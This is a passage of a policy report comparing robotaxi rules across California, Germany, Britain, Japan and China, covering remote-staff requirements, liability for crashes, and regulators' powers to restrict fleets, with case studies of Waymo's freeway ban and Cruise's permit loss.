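Remote driving raises a different problem because a human drives the car from somewhere else. The convention defines a driver as a person who drives, without specifying where that person must sit. According to Shi and colleagues, the UN's road safety forum discussed an informal document in 2024 that groups remote driving, monitoring and assistance together as "remote management". Such documents do not bind any country.

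### California's permits and licences

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an automated car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In a robotaxi, that is apparently the company, which counts as a person under the code, rather than the passenger. In California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the current rules, a passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but does not engage the technology.

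The April 2026 rules, as adopted, also require every remote driver a company uses to hold a state permit. The company must give the California DMV the driver's full name and licence number, describe the circumstances in which it uses remote driving, and explain how it prevents fatigue. Remote drivers also need a clean record similar to a safety driver's. Some provisions of the rules took effect at once and others later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

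Remote assistants need only a valid driving licence and training. The company must certify them for each type of request they handle and keep a list of which requests each assistant can answer. It must also tell the DMV how it decides the number of assistants to have available, but the rule sets no minimum.

The DMV originally proposed a permit for both groups, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies objected that the proposed requirements did not match industry standards for remote staff. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department responded by aligning its definitions of both roles with SAE International's.

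The lighter rules for assistants make sense if the main danger is a person steering badly, but less sense if it is an assistant giving the car a wrong answer, like the one that led a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. In California, someone with a recent drink-driving conviction could legally answer the car's question, as long as they still had a valid licence and the company had trained them.

Both kinds of remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, and follow instructions from emergency crews. During a police stop, they may move it only if an officer tells them to. These powers are useful once someone has noticed a problem, but the staffing rules do not require an assistant to watch the road during ordinary driving.

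Companies that test driverless cars must continuously monitor each car's status and its communication link, using a redundant network. Software could do this monitoring without a person watching the road. The companies must also describe what the car will do if the link fails.

According to the California State Assembly, the DMV has confirmed that it accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. The position is less clear for remote drivers abroad, whose employer must enrol them in a state programme that reports changes to their driving record. Someone who has only driven in Manila will normally have no Californian record.

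According to the assembly's briefing, remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit. A California taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the rules on remote staff to commercial services. It also covers how a manufacturer proves, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, that it can pay for injuries, deaths and damage its cars cause. State law sets the amount at $5 million. This protects an injured person against a company that can't pay, but the person may still have to prove negligence or a defect in the car.

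### Germany's technical supervisor

German law has allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas since 2021. It requires a "technical supervisor", who must be a human being, not a company. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that this person must be able to switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not count as the driver, and the car must be able to drive without constant supervision.

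Under German law, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition, defined as a stop in the safest place possible with the hazard lights on. The car then sends the supervisor information about the scene and proposes manoeuvres. If the supervisor orders a different one, the car must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

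The car must also have a stable, secure radio link to the supervisor. If the link breaks or an intruder gains access, the car must reach a minimal risk condition without help. Both the supervisor and the passengers must be able to switch off the automated driving, after which the car stops by itself.

The detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance which a law of May 2026 amended. As first issued, it required supervisors to have an engineering degree or comparable technical training. This is far stricter than California's standard for assistants, but a mechanical engineering degree may not help a supervisor judge whether a school bus is loading children.

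The compensation rules are simpler for victims than California's. The vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it, is liable for injury and damage even if they did nothing wrong. The only general exception is an outside event such as a natural disaster, and a fault in the car's automation does not normally qualify. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

German law holds a technical supervisor liable only if they breached their duties negligently or intentionally. A driver's burden is heavier, because the law presumes the driver was at fault unless they prove otherwise. A supervisor who received no warning from the car would probably not be liable.

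In the research service's view, the bigger remaining problem is how insurers and manufacturers divide the cost after the victim has been compensated. German courts have had little chance to settle this, because few Level 3 or Level 4 cars were on the country's roads by May 2026.

### When a German car has a remote driver

Germany regulates remote driving separately, through the transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). This ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It makes the remote person the driver in law while they control the vehicle or have a duty to, so someone who walks away from the desk during a trip is still the driver.

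The table compares the German requirements with California's.

| | Remote assistant, California | Remote driver, California | Remote driver, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal permit | No | Yes | No, but the company must name the driver to the authorities |
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid for at least three years | European, held for at least three years |
| Minimum age | None stated | None stated | 21 |
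| Works for | Manufacturer or its contractor | Manufacturer or its contractor | The vehicle's keeper, as an employee |
| Must be in the country | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Vehicles at once | No limit | No limit stated | One |

German remote drivers must also meet the health standards for people who drive passengers for a living and be able to read the screens at their station. More than three points for traffic offences disqualifies them. The keeper has to test their skills regularly, on real trips or in a simulator.

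The ordinance also limits latency. The picture's journey to the driver and the command's journey back may together take no more than 0.2 seconds at full speed. If the delay is longer, the station must display a reduced maximum speed:

reduced speed = current speed × 0.2 / latency

At the reduced speed, the car travels the same distance during the longer delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h. At 0.3 seconds, roughly what Waymo reported for its American assistants, the limit would be 33 km/h. California's requirements for remote drivers contain no comparable figure.

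The driver must slow down safely in the surrounding traffic, because braking hard to meet the new limit could cause the rear-end crashes that Brettin and colleagues simulated. But a speed limit cannot help once the connection has failed completely.

*Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a control centre that moves shared cars to their next location. If the remote driver ran a red light on such a trip, the police could fine them as the driver. A person injured in a crash could claim against both the car's keeper and the remote driver, and the keeper's insurance must cover both.

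The keeper must also store data from the trip and give it to the authorities, or to someone who needs it for a claim. Each keeper must commission an independent study of how remote driving affects safety and the drivers. The final reports are due three years after registration, which could give lawmakers evidence before the ordinance expires.

### Britain's two responsible companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a company in the driver's place. The government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. It must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations.

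The Act uses the term "user in charge" for a person in the car who could take control. When a car has no user in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. If a robotaxi runs a red light, the self-driving entity is the obvious company to hold responsible. If the car then stalls across the junction, the operator has to deal with it. One company could fill both roles, which would avoid arguments between two companies.

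The Act does not require the operator to assign a named person to each car, and it limits what such a person could do. A car legally counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that relied on a remote worker to brake at red lights would not qualify. An operator can still employ people to help passengers or recover stalled cars, and the government can set requirements for these workers in the licensing rules.

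If a self-driving car injures someone, its insurer normally pays first under a separate Act of 2018, so the victim does not have to find out which software fault caused the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

Britain has written one of the clearest laws on company responsibility, but by late 2026 it had hardly used the law because much of the scheme was not yet in effect. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Outside those pilots, trials follow a code of practice that requires a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to take control.

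### Supervisors in Japan and China

Japan makes a company responsible for a driverless service and requires it to appoint a named supervisor. Under amendments to the Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023, the company needs permission from the local public safety commission to run the service. The supervisor, whom the law does not treat as a driver, either rides in the vehicle or monitors it from a control room.

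A remote supervisor must have equipment that delivers pictures and sound from the vehicle. If the equipment stops working properly, the supervisor must end the automated driving immediately. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. If a police officer gives an instruction while the vehicle is stopped, the supervisor must make sure the company follows it.

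These duties mostly apply after something has gone wrong. In Eiheiji, the village where Japan's first Level 4 service ran, one person could monitor three slow electric carts. That person could send help to a stuck cart, but could hardly have watched three traffic lights at once.

Japan relies on an older law on car accidents for compensation. Whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit must pay for injuries unless they can prove, among other things, that they took due care and that the vehicle had no defect. A company will usually find this difficult to prove if its car drove through a red light.

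China's national guidelines on remote safety officers do not settle who is liable for a crash. Cities have to set their own rules on liability until the draft amendments to the Road Traffic Safety Law take effect.

Since August 2022, Shenzhen has put the owner or manager in the driver's place when a fully automated car has no driver on board. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the police deal with the owner or manager. If it is at fault in a crash, the owner or manager compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. Other cities focus more on staff, as Chongqing does with its remote safety officers, but this does not by itself determine who pays if an officer fails to act.

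### The red light in five places

The table applies each law to the robotaxi that ran the red light. The British row assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force.

| | Who answers for the red light? | Is a remote worker at fault? | Who pays first if someone is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer, which receives a notice with no set penalty | Probably not | The company, if it settles or a court finds it liable |
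| Germany | No driver to fine, but regulators can act against the company's approvals | Not without a breach of duty | The keeper or its insurer |
| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity | Probably not | The insurer |
| Japan | The company with permission to run the service | Not without a breach of duty | Whoever runs the vehicle, or its insurer |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager | Probably not | The owner or manager, or its insurer |

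None of these laws would have stopped the car at the light, because nothing from the ADS prompted the remote worker to look. Even the German supervisor, who has more technical training than the law requires elsewhere, can approve a manoeuvre only if the car proposes one or the supervisor has another reason to step in.

California's notice at least goes to the company that can correct the software. But the law attaches no fine to the notice, and according to the state assembly's briefing, it was unclear what action, if any, the DMV would take.

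Germany's law has a different gap. It requires the car's equipment to obey traffic rules, but the authorities cannot fine equipment. The ordinary penalty for running a red light applies to a driver, and the technical supervisor is not one. The authorities can still investigate whether the car meets the conditions of its approval. This is a slow way to deal with a single violation, but it makes sense for repeated ones.

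The answers change if "no assistant connected" means that the radio link had failed. In Germany, the car should already have been moving to a minimal risk condition. In Japan, the supervisor should have ended the automated driving on noticing that the monitoring equipment was down. In California, an investigator would have to compare the car's behaviour with what the company told the DMV it would do. Each case may then involve a second failure besides the misread light.

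A company could truthfully report that no assistant was connected whether the link had failed or was working but unused. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the link worked, as well as whether anyone was using it.

### A person who can act or a company that must answer?

Germany and Japan require a person who can intervene, while Britain holds companies responsible for the result. California regulates remote workers in detail but sends the traffic notice to the manufacturer. These choices reflect a disagreement about what a driver was for, since a driver could both act when something went wrong and be held legally responsible.

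The best reason to require a person is that software cannot solve some problems when they happen, such as a passenger falling ill or a car blocking a fire station. A large penalty for the company next year does little to help a firefighter who needs the car moved now. In the Wuhan outage, a legal duty to keep someone reachable could have mattered more to the passengers than a clear rule about compensation.

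But a law that names a person can lead people to blame that person. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although the NTSB had also blamed Uber's supervision of its drivers.

Remote supervisors face the same risk. Germany's rule that supervisors are liable only for their own fault protects them well, particularly because the keeper still has to compensate the victim.

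Holding the company responsible works better for the red light because the company can find and correct the same fault in every car. But it can also choose to pay the penalties if they cost less than the correction. Britain's Act gives regulators stronger powers than a traffic fine, but they have not yet used them against a robotaxi company. The Act also does not specify how many red lights a careful company's cars may run before the regulator should conclude that the software is unsafe.

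When several companies share the work, it can be unclear which of them is responsible for a crash. One may write the software, another own the cars and a third employ the assistants. Germany solves this for victims by making the keeper pay, and Britain by making the insurer pay. Both let the companies dispute afterwards who bears the final cost. California's insurance requirement guarantees some money, but the victim may still have to establish which company was responsible.

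The strongest arrangement would combine Britain's rule that a company is responsible for how the vehicle drives with Japan's requirement to keep a supervisor in contact with it. A named person could then deal with a stalled car, and the company would be responsible if a car ran a red light without that person seeing it.

### What the UN and Congress might change

International rules have concentrated on the vehicle. The European Union can approve a Level 4 car for all its member countries, but only for up to 1,500 vehicles a year, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. The European Commission chose this limit to gain experience with the first commercial cars before writing rules for larger numbers. An approval covers the car's technology, but not who must supervise the car or pay for a crash in each country.

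A UN working party completed a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it for a June vote to the forum that adopts UN vehicle regulations. These regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one would not have been in force by the start of December even if the vote succeeded. The draft mainly covers how a manufacturer proves that its ADS is safe and monitors it afterwards. It would make approvals more alike between countries, but each country would still need its own law on remote staff and liability.

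The United States had no general federal standard for remote staff in March 2026, when Senator Markey promised a bill to regulate them. Another bill, the SELF-DRIVE Act, was before Congress in May 2026. It would stop states from restricting the introduction of an ADS once its manufacturer has developed a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Sidley expects difficult questions about how much authority states would keep. A company might argue that California's permit for remote drivers is such a restriction, and the state could reply that it has always decided who may drive on its roads. If the company won before Congress passed a bill like Markey's, California could lose its rules for remote staff with no federal ones to replace them.

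## How can police, cities and regulators stop or restrict a fleet?

To stop or redirect a whole fleet, the authorities have to instruct the company, which then instructs the cars. A police officer can drive a single robotaxi away if it has a steering wheel. An emergency call can get a result within minutes, while banning a fleet from certain roads takes days. A company that loses its permit may wait months to get it back, or may never get it back.

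### Minutes: an emergency call

California's emergency duties come from AB 1777, a 2024 state law reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included them in the rules it adopted in April 2026, and they took effect on 1 July 2026.

| Company's duty | Deadline | What has no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Staff an emergency phone line whenever a driverless car is on a public road | Answer within 30 seconds | Moving the car |
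| Give crews near the car a voice link to a remote employee | Connect within 30 seconds | Moving the car |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency zone | Send the direction within two minutes | Getting the cars out |
| Give police and firefighters access to any manual override and train them to use it | None | Gaining control of the car |

The employee who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. AB 1777 also requires this person to have "situational awareness" of all the driverless cars on public roads, which nobody could have for a fleet of a thousand. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires awareness only of the car in question.

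A dispatcher, police officer or other emergency official closes a zone by sending the company a location, such as a junction or street address, and an initial duration. The company has 30 business days to set up the connection after an agency asks for it, so the agency has to ask well before it needs to close a zone.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, not to emptying the zone. A car half a mile inside the boundary needs another two minutes to leave at 15 mph, and in a traffic jam it may not be able to leave at all. In announcing the rules, the California DMV wrote that cars may not enter a closed zone and that a company whose cars do may face restrictions or a suspension. But commenters had objected that a draft of the rule went beyond AB 1777, and the DMV amended it to match the law. A company could therefore argue that it had met its duty by sending the direction in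 time, even if some of its cars stayed.

The manual override rule applies only to cars that have an override. Lorries and other commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt from both that rule and the voice link requirement, although they are the hardest to push out of the way.

### Would these duties have helped?

Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of driverless cars stopping in the wrong place or ignoring an official. The collection cannot be used to estimate how common these incidents are, but it is a useful test of the new duties.

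In Austin, a police officer had to move a Waymo out of an ambulance's way. California's rules did not apply in Texas, and a voice link would probably have been no quicker, because the officer would have had to reach an employee and explain the problem. An officer in Nashville also moved a Waymo that was blocking a downtown junction, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The voice link matters more for a car with no steering wheel, because an officer can't drive it.

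In 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, it moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights flashing. An officer could now ask the company to immobilise the car first. At a hearing in 2024, speakers described a car that drove away from officers during a stop and others that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines. An emergency zone could keep cars away from fallen power lines, but only if someone reports the danger and the company passes on the warning before the cars arrive.

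None of these duties helps when a car misunderstands an officer's gesture and moves a second or two later. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A human driver would normally remember the order to stop after losing sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, and later filed a recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

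Tandon and colleagues object more generally that going through remote staff delays emergency crews, who make decisions in seconds, and adds to their work. Thirty seconds is a long wait for an officer holding back traffic, though it is much shorter than the 53 minutes one call lasted during the San Francisco blackout.

The phone line, the voice link and the emergency zone all depend on the company's staff or its connection to the cars. In an outage like the one in Wuhan, a direction to leave a zone might never reach the cars, which is another reason for an override that works without the network.

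### What San Francisco asked for after 4 July

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, three days after the emergency duties took effect. Traffic jammed, and Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, attributing much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and to gaps in state oversight. In the letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he referred to reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed".

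Lurie asked for an override that works, more openness from companies before, during and after major events, and proof that their systems can cope with a large incident. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons. The claim about the overrides rests on unspecified reports. If it is right, then on a night when many cars needed moving, crews lost the one tool that might have worked without a remote employee.

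Lurie also wrote that state rules did not deal adequately with major incidents, "planned or not". AB 1777 defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action. A fireworks display is planned, so a city probably cannot use an emergency zone to keep robotaxis away before it starts. The city may have to wait until a traffic jam endangers someone, and by then the cars can no longer get out.

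Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from major events could work in the short term in some situations but not permanently. He pointed to people who still need to travel, such as a janitor going home at night or an emergency room technician who has to reach the hospital. Their needs are a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a weaker one against closing a few streets to robotaxis for an evening. The companies must already be able to receive and carry out such closures in an emergency, so extending them to planned events would require a change in the law but little new technology.

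The state of California decides where robotaxis may operate, so San Francisco could not block Waymo's service itself. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service across the city. It cited emergency calls about cars blocking traffic, some for hours. The commission approved the service that August.

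### Days: Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo first let its robotaxis onto freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It later added Miami and Austin.

The first known trouble with closures came in Phoenix, where a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

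Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway and entered a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The automated driving system (ADS) had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For example, a car might have moved between the cones to avoid a hazard in its own lane.

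Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company's first filing with NHTSA, dated 17 June, covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated them all by 29 June.

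*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers were slowing all traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo tried to get past them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

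Waymo narrowed its operations that day so that its cars would meet fewer freeway closures, but on 9 November three more drove through coned-off lanes (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in every other market the same day (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

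On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November, it still had no repair beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with employees behind the wheel. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

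The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, but nearly six months after the seven cars had driven between cones in May. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The California State Assembly's June 2026 briefing lists only two enforcement actions in the DMV's history, neither against Waymo, so Waymo had probably imposed the earlier restrictions on itself or agreed to them.

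In June, Waymo also decided when the cars were ready to return. Now the DMV has to agree, at least in California. This improves oversight, although the DMV will still rely largely on Waymo's own data.

We can't easily tell whether the June software made the cars safer. Waymo's filing describes at least 13 entries in about five weeks before the repair, and the second recall covers 11 incidents in about six weeks of the autumn. But Waymo had more cars by then and had opened freeway service in Austin. It also hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate for either period.

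Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, so they do not raise its injury-crash rate. But construction workers in a closed lane depend on cars staying out of it, and a regulator that waited for an injury before acting would leave them at risk until a car hit one of them.

### Months: how Cruise lost its permit

In 2023 the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit, but it had no formal way to restrict part of a service. That August, the utilities commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco to all hours. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to stop the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

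On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV said Cruise showed officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise never regained them, and in February 2025 it confirmed that its robotaxi service would not return.

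Halving the fleet was a sensible response to blocked streets, because fewer cars could block them at once. But every remaining car still had the fault that caused one to drag the pedestrian. The DMV also discovered how much it depended on the company's account of a crash. Its current rules let it suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

The rules also require a recorder that keeps the car's sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise left out that its car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. The minimum recording would not cover the dragging, although a company may store more.

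### China's permit freeze

China responded to the Wuhan outage by restricting every robotaxi company's expansion, but it did not stop them all from operating. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, called for the safety reviews at a meeting with city officials in April 2026. While new permits were suspended, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start test projects or enter new cities, The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources. Baidu had to stop its service in Wuhan, but its rival Pony.ai kept running its existing cars in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

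The agencies finished an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again in July. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents began filming Baidu's cars back on the streets in early July, about a month before passengers could order them again. Some of the cars had safety drivers inside.

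A freeze on growth was a reasonable first step while nobody outside Baidu knew whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. It limited how many more cars a second outage could stop and let passengers keep the services they already had. But it left every existing car on the road outside Wuhan, so a rival's fleet could still fail if it had the same fault. It also delayed expansion by companies that had done nothing wrong.

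The regulators may know what caused the outage, but unless they publish an explanation, passengers and other cities cannot check whether the review addressed the cause. Chinese regulators had also imposed a freeze in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, so a freeze is not always evidence of a safety problem.

### What California can restrict now

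Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, bar them from certain roads or weather, limit their speed, shorten their hours, or require a test driver or support employee on board. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used about Waymo's freeway driving.

A company that wants to challenge an immediate restriction has five days to request a hearing. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a DMV employee serves as the hearing officer, so the DMV in effect reviews its own order. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction if the data satisfy it, but the rule sets no standard of proof and requires no independent test.

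The DMV can also take the much harsher step of immediately suspending a permit for any vehicles under an open federal recall of their ADS. Waymo's second freeway recall appears to cover its entire fleet, so the DMV could apparently have stopped all of Waymo's driverless service in California. Instead, it banned the cars only from freeways, which dealt with the known danger and left passengers with more than half a million rides a week across Waymo's cities. Such a restriction is proportionate as long as the fault is confined to freeways.

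To get a commercial permit, a company must also submit a safety case that covers cyber-security and its day-to-day operations as well as the driving. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it.

A company with a permit must submit an updated safety case before it makes any of seven changes, such as moving to a new type of road, entering a new area or raising its top speed by more than 15 mph. Adding cars isn't one of the seven, so a company could apparently double its fleet on the same streets without updating its safety case, even though one server failure could then stop twice as many cars. Adding fleet size to the list would require the company to show that its remote staff, recovery crews and servers could support the larger fleet.

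### Reports and notices

Before April 2026, the DMV learned about immobilised cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report how long each immobilisation lasted, what they tried before someone drove the car, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. They must also report whether several of their cars were immobilised at the same time, which is an early sign of a common-cause failure.

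The counts in these reports can be misleading. A high count may reflect sabotage, since activists immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A count may also be low because it leaves out cars that eventually drove on by themselves, as in the San Francisco blackout.

An immobilisation report would not have revealed the freeway entries either. A car that drives into a closed lane and out again has not crashed or got stuck, and its ADS may report no failure. Companies with commercial permits must report their mileage, but they don't have to separate out miles driven through construction zones. They must report hard braking only during testing. The DMV may have to learn of such cases from a police officer, a passenger's video or the company itself.

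Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance under AB 1777 for traffic violations by driverless cars. A notice carries no set penalty and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Phil Ting, the assembly member who wrote the law, argued that with enough notices the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024).

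That could work if the DMV receives the notices. Officers do not have to send it copies, so the DMV depends on each company to submit the notices about its own cars. According to Land Line, critics have pointed out that AB 1777 specifies no consequence for a company that fails to do so. Requiring the police to send copies directly to the DMV would cost very little, and the DMV could then compare them with what the companies submit.

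Even complete notices would need context, because a company with 1,000 cars will receive more of them than one with 50, and officers can report only what they see. The DMV now has the mileage data to calculate notices per mile, and after a notice it can ask for the car's video and its steering and braking commands. If one type of violation keeps happening, the DMV can restrict the company's permit. A restriction would be a more serious penalty than a traffic fine, but the DMV has not said how many notices would lead to one.

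SB 1246 takes effect in July 2028 and introduces fines for robotaxis that obstruct an emergency response for more than 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is a long time for a patient in an ambulance, so the DMV's power to restrict permits will still matter for shorter delays.

### Do the rules cost too much?

Companies objected to several of these requirements while the DMV was writing them. According to the law firm Covington, they complained that the safety case went beyond the industry's own definition and that outside reviewers might leak confidential information. The DMV rejected the first complaint and responded to the second by promising confidentiality agreements. Covington adds that the state's reports overlap with those that NHTSA already requires.

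Reporting crashes to both California and NHTSA adds little work, because the state accepts the federal format. California will also keep collecting crash reports if NHTSA stops. The extra work of reporting immobilised cars is easier to justify, because the DMV previously had to get that information from the news.

The testing requirements delay small companies more than large ones. A company must drive 25,000 test miles before it applies to change its permit, even if it only wants to operate on different days of the week. A hundred cars driving 125 miles a day would cover that distance in two days, while five cars would need 40 days. Covington warns that companies will have to allow for such delays when planning changes. The DMV could reduce these delays without much risk by dropping the mileage requirement for minor changes and keeping it for new kinds of road.

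Companies that operate in several states also face different rules in each. Covington suggests that some of California's requirements, such as the voice link, may intrude on NHTSA's authority over vehicle equipment, so federal law could override them. Under AB 1777, NHTSA's regulations take precedence where the two conflict. There is a good case for a national equipment standard, since firefighters need the voice link as much in Phoenix as in San Francisco.

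The case for a single national rule is weaker for restricting a service, because a city's dispatchers know which streets have fires and a state's highway patrol sees which cars drive into construction zones. In April, May and June 2026, Waymo appears to have decided on its own when to take its cars off the freeways and when to return them. If Congress took away the states' power to restrict driverless cars, it would have to let NHTSA restrict them just as quickly, or companies would again make most of those decisions themselves.
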